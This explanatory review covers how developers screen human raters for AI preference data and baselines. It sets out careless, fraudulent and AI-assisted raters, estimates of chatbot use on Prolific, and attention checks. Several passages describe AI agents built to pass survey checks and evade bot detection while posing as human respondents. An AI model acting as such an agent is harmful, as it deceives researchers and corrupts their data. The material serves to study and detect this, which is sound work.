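# Survey quality screens for human raters in AI preference data and evaluations

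## Human raters and what quality screens try to catch

A quality screen is a rule for deciding whether to keep a respondent's answers. Survey researchers use several, such as questions with an obvious answer, minimum completion times and checks for people who took part twice. Developers and testers of AI systems use many of the same rules because they too depend on people who answer questions online for money. A rater is someone they pay or recruit to judge, compare or write AI outputs, or to take a test as the human reference. Most of this work produces preference data or human baselines. Preference data are records of which of two or more AI answers a person judged better, and developers use them to train and evaluate models. A human baseline is people's measured performance on a test, against which a model's score is compared.

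Some raters do not read what they judge, and others let a chatbot decide. In both cases the developer does not get the human judgment it paid for, but the two behaviours look very different in the data, so a rule that finds one can miss the other completely.

### One comparison, from click to reward model

Preference data matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes RLHF in four steps. First, people rank a language model's outputs. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same outputs. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any output. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model until its outputs score higher.

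*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI, choosing them with a screening test. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Software then split each ranking into pairs, 6 from four answers and 36 from nine, so one careless ranking of nine answers can add 36 unreliable comparisons to the dataset.

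In the notation of *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), each pair becomes a record with four entries: the prompt, the two answers, and a label of 0 or 1 for the preferred answer. The record doesn't include how long the rater looked at the answers or whether a chatbot made the choice, so researchers who want that information later have to save it separately at the time.

The reward model reads a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a number r(x, y). Training lowers the average, over all pairs, of

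−log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores thus stands for the log odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If 80% of raters prefer answer A, the gap should settle near ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

Cai and Li also offer a simple model of carelessness. If a share p of the population prefers answer A, a given rater picks A with probability

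1/2 + η(p − 1/2),

where η runs from 0 (a coin-tosser) to 1 (full attention). Put in p = 0.8 and η = 0.5 and the rater picks A only 65% of the time. A reward model fitted to such raters learns a gap of 0.62 instead of 1.39. It still ranks A above B, but much less firmly.

A rater who copies a chatbot's verdicts biases the scores toward whatever the chatbot prefers, even though the labels may be perfectly consistent. With enough labels, a developer can recover the right order when some raters answer at random, but more copied labels only make the chatbot's bias look better established.

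Larger projects screen raters during the work as well as at hiring. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset bought through a vendor, with raters divided by country and language into groups of 500. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase, and the project removed more than 350 raters who failed several quality or performance checks.

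### One human baseline, from recruitment to score

For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the same questions from nine existing datasets. They recruited 424 people on Prolific, a platform where researchers hire study participants, from a pool Prolific had already qualified for AI work. Participants were paid £15 an hour and answered an average of 18 questions in 53 minutes, about three minutes per question.

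The interface disabled copying and pasting. The researchers let participants search the internet and use AI tools, but told them not to rely exclusively on AI. They mixed three attention checks, unrelated to the questions, into the tasks and dropped the four people who failed, which left 420 participants. They then took the majority vote of up to three answers per question. On the test questions, excluding one nearly solved dataset, the majority vote was right 49.9% of the time and individual answers were right 43.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%.

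An attention check could not enforce the rule on AI use, since a rater who asks a chatbot about every question can still read and follow a simple instruction. The paste block stops raters from pasting in a chatbot's written answer, but they can still read which option it chose in another window and click that one.

One of the datasets, the graduate-level science test GPQA Diamond, shows how much this could matter. Individuals scored 38.3% on it and GPT-5-mini scored 68.2%. If a fifth of the human answers were random guesses among four options, the remaining people scored about 42%, but if that fifth came from a chatbot as good as GPT-5-mini, they scored about 31%. The published score is consistent with both. The correct GPQA answer was also always option 1, so a rater who clicked the top option every time would have had a perfect score. Xu and colleagues think it unlikely that this materially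 affected the results.

Readers of most benchmarks get much less information. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that read images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for its raters. But a baseline is less useful the more the conditions differ between people and models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) asks that both get the same instructions, response format and access to tools, and those conditions no longer match if a rater uses a chatbot without declaring it.

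### Where raters come from

Academic studies and many baselines use raters from research platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where anyone who meets the entry conditions can take a task. AI developers more often buy labels from data vendors, who recruit and manage the raters. Ziegler and colleagues bought labels from Scale AI for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), sending the company written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Anthropic still works this way. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, describes workers from "data work platforms" who do preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

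As models have improved, vendors have moved toward hiring professionals. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, one of the largest vendors, says about 30,000 professionals work for it each week. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows one of them through a video interview with an AI interviewer, a contract, a background check, and the installation of monitoring software on her computer.

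Some evaluators recruit raters individually instead of using crowdworkers. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, used 24 researchers with recent jobs at places like OpenAI and Google DeepMind, paid them to read up on their field beforehand, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results.

Raters' temptations depend on how they are paid. A rater paid a flat fee per task earns more by rushing, while one paid $400 an hour gains by getting onto the project and staying on it even when the work is too hard for them.

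### Five kinds of bad rater

Krosnick, in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), proposed that when a good answer takes real mental effort, some survey respondents settle for a merely satisfactory one, which he called satisficing. Respondents may satisfice mildly, by searching memory or weighing the evidence incompletely, or completely, by doing neither and just picking an answer. A paid rater who satisfices does just enough to get paid.

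A *disengaged* rater satisfices so heavily that their answers carry little or no information. Survey researchers designed most of their screens to catch this kind of rater.

An *unqualified or fraudulent* rater lacks the skill or identity claimed on the application, but may still be trying hard. Futurism, citing internal documents that the magazine Inc. obtained, described a Scale AI programme that was meant to supply Google with subject experts. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of spam, which the documents described as gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes", and many were paid anyway. Some of these false experts were using a chatbot, which shows that the kinds of problem rater can overlap.

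A *rater with several accounts* may give decent answers and still distort the vote count. When the majority of three answers decides a question, one person with two accounts can outvote the other rater.

An *AI-assisted* rater takes some or all of an answer from a chatbot. The last kind, an *AI agent*, is software that completes the task with no person answering. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes these as two ends of a scale with no clear cut-off. For example, a person may ask a chatbot only for a translation, or may start an agent and step in when it meets a test for bots.

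The table lists the traces that each kind might leave. None of them is certain, and honest raters leave some of them too.

| Kind of rater | Time | Answer pattern | Text | Account data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | Too fast to have read, or long idle gaps | Same option or position repeated; near-random choices | Very short or off the point | Usually clean |
| Unqualified or fraudulent | Often normal | Errors where the claimed skill is needed | Confident mistakes, filler | Credentials or location that do not fit |
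| Several accounts | Overlapping or back-to-back sessions | Matching answers across accounts | Reused sentences | Shared device, network or payment details |
| AI-assisted | Normal, perhaps with pauses away from the page | Consistent, close to a chatbot's choices | Fluent, pasted, stock phrases | Usually clean |
| AI agent | Steady, or made to look human | Coherent; passes simple checks | Fluent; may follow text hidden from people | Sometimes a poor bot-detection score |

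Free-text answers reveal the most about response quality. Rilla and colleagues received answers such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do" to their open questions. Preference comparisons often ask only for a click, which leaves no text to inspect. Even when text was available, the study's checks missed some bad answers, and Rilla and colleagues found identical nonsense from several participants who had passed every check.

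For about twenty years, online researchers could rely on the rule of thumb that "careful, coherent responding is good data", as *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts it. The rule worked reasonably well for spotting disengaged people, but chatbots write careful, coherent responses by default. The article argues that the rule no longer works because AI agents now pass nearly all the conventional checks.

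### How to score a screen

*Just Be Human* (2026), a study of how to tell language models from people by their cognitive biases, reports a typical set of exclusions. The researchers dropped 86 of 1,000 Prolific participants: 43 for taking longer than 15 minutes, 29 for failing an attention check, 13 for missing or incomplete data, and one for finishing in under 90 seconds. They say they cannot rule out AI-written answers among the 914 they kept. The counts don't measure how many of the 86 were bad raters or how many bad raters remain among the 914.

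Two numbers describe a screen's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of bad raters that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of good raters that it flags by mistake. A project manager with a list of flagged people usually wants a third number, precision, which is the share of those flagged who really are bad. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of bad raters in the pool:

precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

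A screen with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% would be very good. If 1% of 1,000 raters are bad, it flags 9 of the 10 bad raters and about 20 of the 990 good ones, so its precision, the share of flagged raters who are bad, is only about 31%. If 30% are bad, it flags 270 of the 300 bad raters and 14 of the 700 good ones, and its precision is about 95%.

A screen with high precision can still leave bad raters in the dataset. In the second pool, 30 of the 716 raters who passed the screen were bad, or about 4%. In the first pool, where most of the flagged raters were good, one of the 971 who passed was bad.

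*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination* puts reported use of language models in text-heavy crowd work at close to one third, so a prevalence of 30% is plausible. But a screen's sensitivity differs for each kind of bad rater. Suppose honest raters accidentally fail an attention check 2% of the time, and AI-assisted raters fail it at the same rate. Precision then equals prevalence, so the flagged group contains the same proportion of AI-assisted raters as the whole pool, and the check does no better than random selection. If AI assistance makes raters less likely to fail than honest raters, a flag is mild evidence of honesty.

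### When there is no answer key

A baseline question usually has a right answer, at least on paper. Most preference comparisons do not. Ziegler and colleagues noted in 2019 that their comparisons lacked an unambiguous ground truth, especially when the two outputs were similar. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the everyday version: one user likes a detailed answer and another finds it wordy. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that raters can also disagree about the question. "Helpful" may mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another, and each can apply that meaning with complete consistency. (Some raters have no stable preference at all.)

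Honest disagreement can look like carelessness. Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, while a second group that had not taken the screening test agreed on 77.3%. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Disagreement on about a quarter of comparisons therefore seems normal, even among people who care about the result.

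A rater who picks at random between two responses agrees with anyone about half the time, so a screen based on agreement has little room to distinguish random raters from careful ones. For example, a project might compare each rater with a colleague on ten pairs of responses and flag anyone who agrees on fewer than seven. If careful raters agree 73% of the time, independently on each pair, this rule flags 83% of random raters and also 27% of careful ones. If one in ten raters picks at random, only about a quarter of those flagged are random raters. Comparing raters on more pairs would make the screen much more accurate, provided that each rater stays equally careful throughout.

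They would not help settle whether disagreement is an error in the first place. Coyne argues that this depends on what the developer wants raters for. If raters are there to apply the designers' standards to new cases, the designers can write an answer key and treat departures from it as mistakes. If raters are there to show what a population finds offensive, or to decide on its behalf, agreement is the wrong test, and a rater who is often in the minority may be reporting what the developer wanted to learn.

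## How often human raters use AI

The precision of a screen for AI use depends on how common AI use is. Estimates for people doing paid tasks online range from about 1% to almost half. Much of that spread arises because some researchers count people who have ever asked a chatbot for help with a paid task, while others count pieces of work done with such help, which can give a figure dozens of times smaller.

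Researchers have detected AI use by training software to recognise a chatbot's prose, asking people whether they used one, logging copying and pasting, and, most recently, comparing people's ChatGPT histories with their records of paid work.

### Summaries that read like ChatGPT

An early estimate dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words, a task they chose because it is laborious for people but easy for a chatbot. They also had summaries that workers had written for a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed.

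They used the old summaries to train a small language model to distinguish human from ChatGPT summaries in this one task. The data were 128 of the old summaries, the original abstracts, and 320 summaries they generated with ChatGPT. The model correctly classified 99% of the summaries held back for testing, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it. GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, detected only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

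The researchers then collected 46 new summaries from 44 workers. The classifier attributed 21 of them (46%) to ChatGPT when the cut-off was a probability of 50%, and 15 (33%) when the cut-off was 98%. The published range of 33–46% therefore comes from two settings of one classifier. The sampling error is larger than that range suggests, since the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure alone runs from 20% to 45%. Keystroke logs gave the result some support, because the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed entirely in the answer box.

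A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific with 168 people and gave them no instructions about AI. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, they estimated that 33–35% of the summaries came from a chatbot. The classifier flagged 55% of summaries whose writers had copied and pasted text and 9% of the others. That 9% could include people who retyped a chatbot's answer as well as people who wrote their own summaries and were wrongly flagged. If all of them wrote their own, the classifier wrongly flagged the same share of honest writers who pasted, and it caught every chatbot summary, the true rate would still be about 27%.

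They then tried to lower the rate by splitting 720 Prolific workers among nine versions of the task, which combined different requests with different obstacles. Without any request or obstacle, the estimated rate was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the instructions told workers not to use ChatGPT and the abstract appeared as an image, and to 15.8% when the same ban was combined with disabled copying and pasting. Politely asking workers to use their own words made almost no difference.

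Checking the quality of the summaries would not have exposed the chatbot users, because summaries the classifier labelled synthetic kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it labelled human. The summaries labelled synthetic were also much more similar to one another. Workers told not to use AI kept slightly fewer keywords, so the ban may have lowered quality somewhat.

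This was in the summer of 2023, and some of the obstacles are less effective now. For example, chatbots can now read an abstract in an image. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, predicted that workers would also use chatbots for multiple-choice questions and image labelling, if they weren't already.

### What people admit and what they paste

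Veselovsky and colleagues ended the 720-person experiment by asking workers whether they had used ChatGPT for the task. In the group of about 80 people who faced no restrictions, 15.8% said yes, while the classifier's estimate was 27.6%. The researchers also counted near-certain cases, such as people who finished impossibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's web page, and these made up 10.9% of the same group.

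Across all nine groups, 31 workers had almost certainly used a chatbot, but only 11 of them admitted it. Of the other 689 workers, 31 also admitted using one. Asking people therefore finds some users whom other methods miss, but in this experiment it also missed about two-thirds of the most obvious ones.

*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) asked about habits instead of a single task. The researchers surveyed around 800 people on Prolific and promised that admitting to AI use would not affect their access to future studies, according to a Stanford business school article, *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024). Nearly a third of respondents said they had used a chatbot to help answer open-ended questions. Most of them said they did so sometimes, and fewer than 10% of the whole sample said they did so very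 often.

The most common reason participants gave for using AI was needing help to express their thoughts. Many also said they used it when instructions were unclear. Forty percent of the participants had taken at least seven surveys in the previous 24 hours. The "nearly a third" figure includes both people who used a chatbot in one survey out of a hundred and people who used it in every survey, so researchers can't use it to work out how many answers in a dataset came from AI.

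Paste counts are even harder to interpret. In a pilot study on Prolific, Rilla and colleagues logged copying and pasting on one page, where participants answered an open-ended question, and found that 45% copied or pasted. They disabled both actions for the main study, and 4.7% of participants still tried to copy or paste. The researchers added several bot checks at the same time, so the paste block may not account for the whole drop.

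Neither number is a rate of AI use, because someone may copy a question to translate it or paste in an answer they drafted in a word processor. A person who reads a chatbot's reply on their phone and types it out also leaves no paste event. In the Mechanical Turk study, workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but it was often wording from the original abstract. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) describes a more careful approach, in which researchers compared flagged participants' keystrokes with their final answers by hand.

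### Checking ChatGPT histories against Prolific records

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, October 2026) counts AI use by matching people's ChatGPT conversations to the Prolific studies they were taking at the time. This method doesn't rely on the style of an answer or on people admitting they used AI.

The researchers started with 767 people in the United States, Britain and Canada who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier, unrelated study. All of them used ChatGPT at least once a week and had completed more than ten Prolific studies. In the summer of 2026 the researchers asked them for their Prolific records, without telling them that they had been chosen for their chat histories. The 408 people with usable records had made 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February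 2026, or about 1,750 submissions per person.

The researchers checked whether participants had sent ChatGPT messages while working on each submission, and found messages for 12,564 submissions (1.76%). GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then classified these conversations by whether ChatGPT had supplied, or materially added to, an answer the participant was meant to provide. It classified 7,100 submissions as AI-assisted, or 1.00% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.72–1.32%). The lead author classified a random sample of 100 of the 12,564 submissions by hand and reached the same result as the model on 88.

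The model can't have missed much, because the rate would have been only 1.76% even if every conversation that overlapped with a study had been about that study.

Most of the 408 people (68.4%) had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5% had done so on 2% or more of their submissions. The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the group, made 64.1% of the assisted submissions, or around 217 each. Without them, the overall rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.40%. They were also very active on Prolific, and the published figures imply that even they used ChatGPT on only about 5% or 6% of their submissions.

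Most people who used ChatGPT seem to have consulted it on particular questions rather than throughout a study. Of the assisted submissions, 40% involved a single exchange. In the rest, the time from first to last message was typically 29% of the time spent on the study.

The most worrying result for preference data is that people used ChatGPT for something subjective or personal, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation, in 55.1% of assisted submissions. In 52.2%, they used it for knowledge, comprehension or reasoning, the kind of question that makes up most human baselines. These categories overlap because one submission could contain several exchanges. In addition, 52.6% of assisted submissions involved a bounded response, meaning a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers does not cover bounded responses because it checks only open-ended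 questions.

Researchers also paid for nearly all of this work, approving 99.6% of assisted submissions and 99.7% of unassisted ones. Sehgal and colleagues confirmed by hand that 61 assisted submissions came from studies whose visible instructions prohibited AI. Researchers had decided whether to pay for 60 of these, and they paid for all 60. People who broke the rule therefore rarely lost money by it, though researchers may still have noticed the AI use and left those answers out of the analysis.

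The 1% figure covers only one chatbot and one platform, Prolific, which is one of the better ones. Of the 408 people, 76.5% used another AI service more than once a month. If they had used those services on as many additional submissions as they used ChatGPT, the rate would be about 2%. On the other hand, choosing weekly ChatGPT users probably raised the estimate. People donated their own histories, so deleted conversations would be missing, and those with a lot to hide may have been less willing to share. However, the researchers found that people who withheld their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who shared them. The histories also show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what the person then submitted.

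Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers not selected for AI use. They asked 504 directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study, and 11.3% said yes. The other 1,996 took part in a *list experiment*, a way of asking about sensitive behaviour without learning any individual's answer. Each person saw short lists of statements and reported only how many were true. A given list included the statement about AI for some people but not for others. From the difference in average counts between these groups, the researchers estimated that 14.2% had used AI.

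Those figures are hard to reconcile with the chat histories. In a follow-up with 500 of the people surveyed, 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it on a study, as 68% of the donors had, at least 43% of all the workers should have said yes. The donors may be unusual, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. Embarrassment may not be the main reason either, since the anonymous method did not produce a significantly higher figure. People who have taken well over a thousand studies could easily forget using ChatGPT on one of them.

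### Why 1% and 30% can both be right

The table puts the main estimates together. All of them come from Prolific except the one from Mechanical Turk.

| Source | People and date | Method | What the figure counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 44 Mechanical Turk workers, June 2023 | Text classifier | Summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | 168 workers, July 2023 | Text classifier | Summaries | 33–35% |
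| Veselovsky and colleagues | About 80 unrestricted workers, July 2023 | Self-report | People, on this task | 15.8% |
| Zhang, Xu and Alvero | About 800 participants | Self-report | People who had ever used AI on written answers | Nearly a third |
| Rilla and colleagues | Pilot study participants | Paste events | People who copied or pasted | 45% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 504 workers, July 2026 | Self-report | People who had ever used AI on a study | 11.3% |
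| Sehgal and colleagues | 408 weekly ChatGPT users, 2022–2026 | Direct observation | People who had ever used ChatGPT on a study | 68.4% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | The same 408 people | Direct observation | Submissions | 1.00% |

The most likely reason for the gap between 30% and 1% is the difference in tasks. Veselovsky and colleagues deliberately chose a task that invites people to use a chatbot, while Sehgal and colleagues counted everything their participants did on Prolific for more than three years. As a hypothetical example, if 30% of submissions used AI in the 3% of those studies where it was as tempting as in summarising a medical abstract, and 0.1% did in all the others, the overall rate would be about 1%. A low average can therefore hide heavy AI use in a few vulnerable tasks. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* also rates text-heavy tasks as highest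 risk and supervised or identity-checked settings as lower risk.

A change over time seems a less likely explanation. Chatbots improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, yet Sehgal and colleagues found no increase in the share of assisted submissions. The platform can't explain the difference either, because both the 30% and the 1% came from studies of Prolific workers.

Neither figure transfers directly to preference data. A rater who clicks on the better of two short answers has little to gain from using AI. Comparing two long answers about tax law and then writing a paragraph to justify the choice is much closer to the summarising task. Sehgal and colleagues also found that AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and professional rating work is often both. They do not report a separate rate for comparisons of AI answers. A project manager might reasonably plan for AI use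 of a few per cent on simple comparisons and far more where raters have to write, but that is a guess based on similar kinds of work.

If prevalence is as low as 1%, even a very good screen flags mostly honest people, which would also change how a manager should treat a flag.

### AI agents, and the argument about them

AI agents should be counted separately from human raters who use AI. In a 2026 study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Gordon and colleagues looked for agents among survey participants supplied by 13 companies. Their detection tool flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk and fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from the other 12 companies.

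Even the flagged responses may not have come from AI agents. Gordon told Retraction Watch that they showed poor comprehension and consistency, which is typical of the simple scripted bots that have filled in surveys for decades. When his team ran AI agents through the same survey, the agents did better than people on nearly every measure.

Prolific paid for the study, two of its authors work there, and another used to advise the company. Prolific also built the detector and has not released it to outside researchers, as the political scientist Sean Westwood pointed out to Retraction Watch. Low rates of AI use are good for Prolific's business. In an open letter about the debate, its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, cites the results as evidence that the threat is still more hypothetical than real on the platforms researchers use.

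In the company's tests, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With so few people tested, the true false-positive rate could still be 2%. A result below 1% could therefore consist entirely of false positives. It could also underestimate agent use if agents in real surveys behave differently from the five systems tested.

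An independent comparison appeared in October 2026. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave a survey with hidden and visible AI tests to people on seven platforms. They also gave it to 211 people in person, so that they knew how often real humans fail. The share who failed at least one of the five best tests was:

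| Group | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In-person participants | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

These are much higher than Gordon's figures, but they don't count only agents. A person at home who pastes in an answer or looks one up can also fail some of the tests, and the supervised participants had little chance to do either. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant, and the samples were small, between 76 and 205 people per platform. In both studies, Mechanical Turk did far worse than the other platforms. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so fewer new projects will have that problem.

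Westwood set off much of this debate in 2025, when he built an AI agent that passed standard survey checks and called such agents a potential existential threat to online survey research. In 2026 he and Samuel Frederick argued that contamination was already "real and substantial". Zhang, Walatka and colleagues describe their evidence, which is based on typing speed and pasting, as an initial audit of one platform. Sehgal and colleagues cite the same letter for a projection that AI help on 4.4% of responses would inflate a survey result by 2.3 percentage points.

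Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that this debate mixes up three things: a person asking a chatbot for help with an answer, a person sending an agent to complete a survey from a link, and agents that join a platform, build up an account history and keep earning money without any human involvement. The third is much harder. Platforms such as Prolific track identities, devices and behaviour across many studies, and passing one survey's checks does not show that an agent could evade this tracking. They also complained that Westwood had withheld his agent's code, and that Westwood and Frederick had not published their questionnaire, sampling procedure or analysis. They thought the reported rate was probably higher than a researcher would see after ordinary quality controls.

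The journal *PNAS* rejected their reply in May 2026, and they published it themselves. They declare that Gordon works for Prolific and that Rothschild used to advise it. Both men also co-wrote the study that relies on Prolific's unreleased detector, so their complaint about missing methods applies to that study too.

The distinction between the three kinds of AI use remains valid. Typing speed and pasting can show that someone probably didn't compose an answer in the box, but not whether a person was present. Other researchers have had the same difficulty with different signals. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, another reply in the dispute, argues that unusual response times do not imply bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* criticises an earlier study that used raw Mechanical Turk data and treated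 anyone who failed an attention check as a bot.

Later evidence favours the lower estimates of how often raters use AI, at least on Prolific. Sehgal and colleagues' figure of 1% covers people who got help from ChatGPT, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that only 1.5% of Prolific participants failed their most effective single test, which was based on typing. Neither study depended on Prolific's detector. The evidence is less reassuring for projects on other platforms, where failure rates were higher and nobody has matched chat histories to people's work.

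An AI agent can already evade detection, but using one may not yet be profitable. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues had an expert with full knowledge of their tests build such an agent, and the tests they ran on it never caught it. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. That cost is a much stronger deterrent in cheap surveys than in expert rating work, where an hour can pay hundreds of dollars.

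### Dismissals on commercial projects

Public evidence about the data vendors that supply AI developers comes mostly from leaked documents and interviews. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique several possible answers. The contractors could use a chatbot for all of these tasks.

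*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026 that several contractors had lost their jobs on OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. One contractor said this happened "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI, saying they had needed a little boost and had felt no joy in the job. They shared what they presented as a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

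Other contractors review the work and look for signs of AI. Their instructions forbid detection tools such as GPTZero because "they are not reliable". Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. If they suspect someone, they must not explain why, since that would help the person hide AI use next time. They must "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Typical clues are repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and very fast work.

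Most of these clues are in the writing. A rater who copies a chatbot's choice after a believable pause and adds a few clumsy words of explanation would probably escape detection, while an honest rater who writes like a chatbot could be wrongly suspected. In the contractors' Slack channels, people post examples and ask whether they are AI, and one contractor said the answer was usually yes. But these examples already looked suspicious, and colleagues' opinions do not establish who wrote them.

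Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor. The company told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes any expert whose misuse it confirms.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, described giving bad ratings that a ban on AI would not prevent. This person sometimes chose at random without paying attention, and at other times deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training.

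Deliberately reversed ratings also do more damage than random ones. In Cai and Li's model of carelessness, a random choice has an attention value of 0, while a deliberate reversal would correspond to −1. If careful raters prefer answer A 80% of the time, a saboteur picks it 20% of the time, so one of each averages 50%, the same as two people choosing at random. The reversed ratings cancel the careful ones, whereas random ratings would only dilute them. A saboteur must also read well enough to identify the worse answer, so they could easily pass an attention check.

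Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme for Google had the same problem in 2023 and 2024, before the current projects. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, retells the 2025 investigation by the magazine Inc. and gives more detail on how the screening failed. Some contributors whom the company caught came back through a VPN, which hides a computer's location. A former queue manager said that there were no background checks and that another team had once sent 800 spammers to the manager's project. Supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, an AI-text detector of the kind that OpenAI's reviewers may no longer use. Some memos called for barring or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan.

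Scale AI rejected the story as full of inaccuracies. Its spokesperson said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before anything reached customers. In that statement, the spokesperson did not deny that contributors submitted spam. The disagreement is over how much of it reached Google, and neither Landymore's account nor the company's statement includes a figure.

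Another set of Scale AI files shows that screening also excluded some workers by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider reviewed 85 documents that the company had left open to anyone with the link. They included spreadsheets that marked some workers as cheating and others as mistakenly banned.

None of these cases gives a rate of AI use. "Tons" of people in a group of thousands could mean 1% or 20%. A count of dismissals would not give a rate either, because it would miss raters who weren't caught and include some who had done nothing wrong. To get a rate, a vendor would have to check a random sample of all its raters by a method that doesn't depend on how their writing looks. Vendors that already install monitoring software on raters' computers may be able to do this, at least for chatbots used on the same computer.

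## Attention checks

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it can answer correctly, because the answer is either given in the question or obvious. Researchers use these questions to find disengaged respondents, who often get them wrong. The checks suit preference data because they don't require an answer key for the real comparisons. A developer can tell whether a rater clicked the button named in the instructions, even though the developer can't know which of two poems the rater ought to prefer.

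### Four kinds of check

In an *instructed item*, researchers state the answer they want, for example "select the second answer". Kung and colleagues (2018) credit such items with "great success in screening out careless survey respondents". Instructed items are easy to add to rating work. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three in every bundle of 30 posts that participants labelled, and discarded the work of anyone who failed two of the three.

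A *bogus item* is a statement that researchers expect every careful person to answer the same way, such as "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns" (Meade and Craig, 2012). But when Curran and Hauser (2019) had people speak aloud while answering such items, some gave valid reasons for the supposedly wrong answer. This happened much more with some items than with others, so a project should test its bogus items on careful people first.

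Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced a harder attention check. An *instructional manipulation check* looks like the questions around it, but its instructions are to ignore the usual way of answering and do something else. Their on-screen example seemed to be about sports, but the instructions were to click the title of the page and not select any sports.

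A *comprehension check* is a question about the material itself. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 students and researchers to compare versions of a chatbot's answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Along with questions about preference, they asked one with a right answer: "Which version presents the advertisement earlier in the response?"

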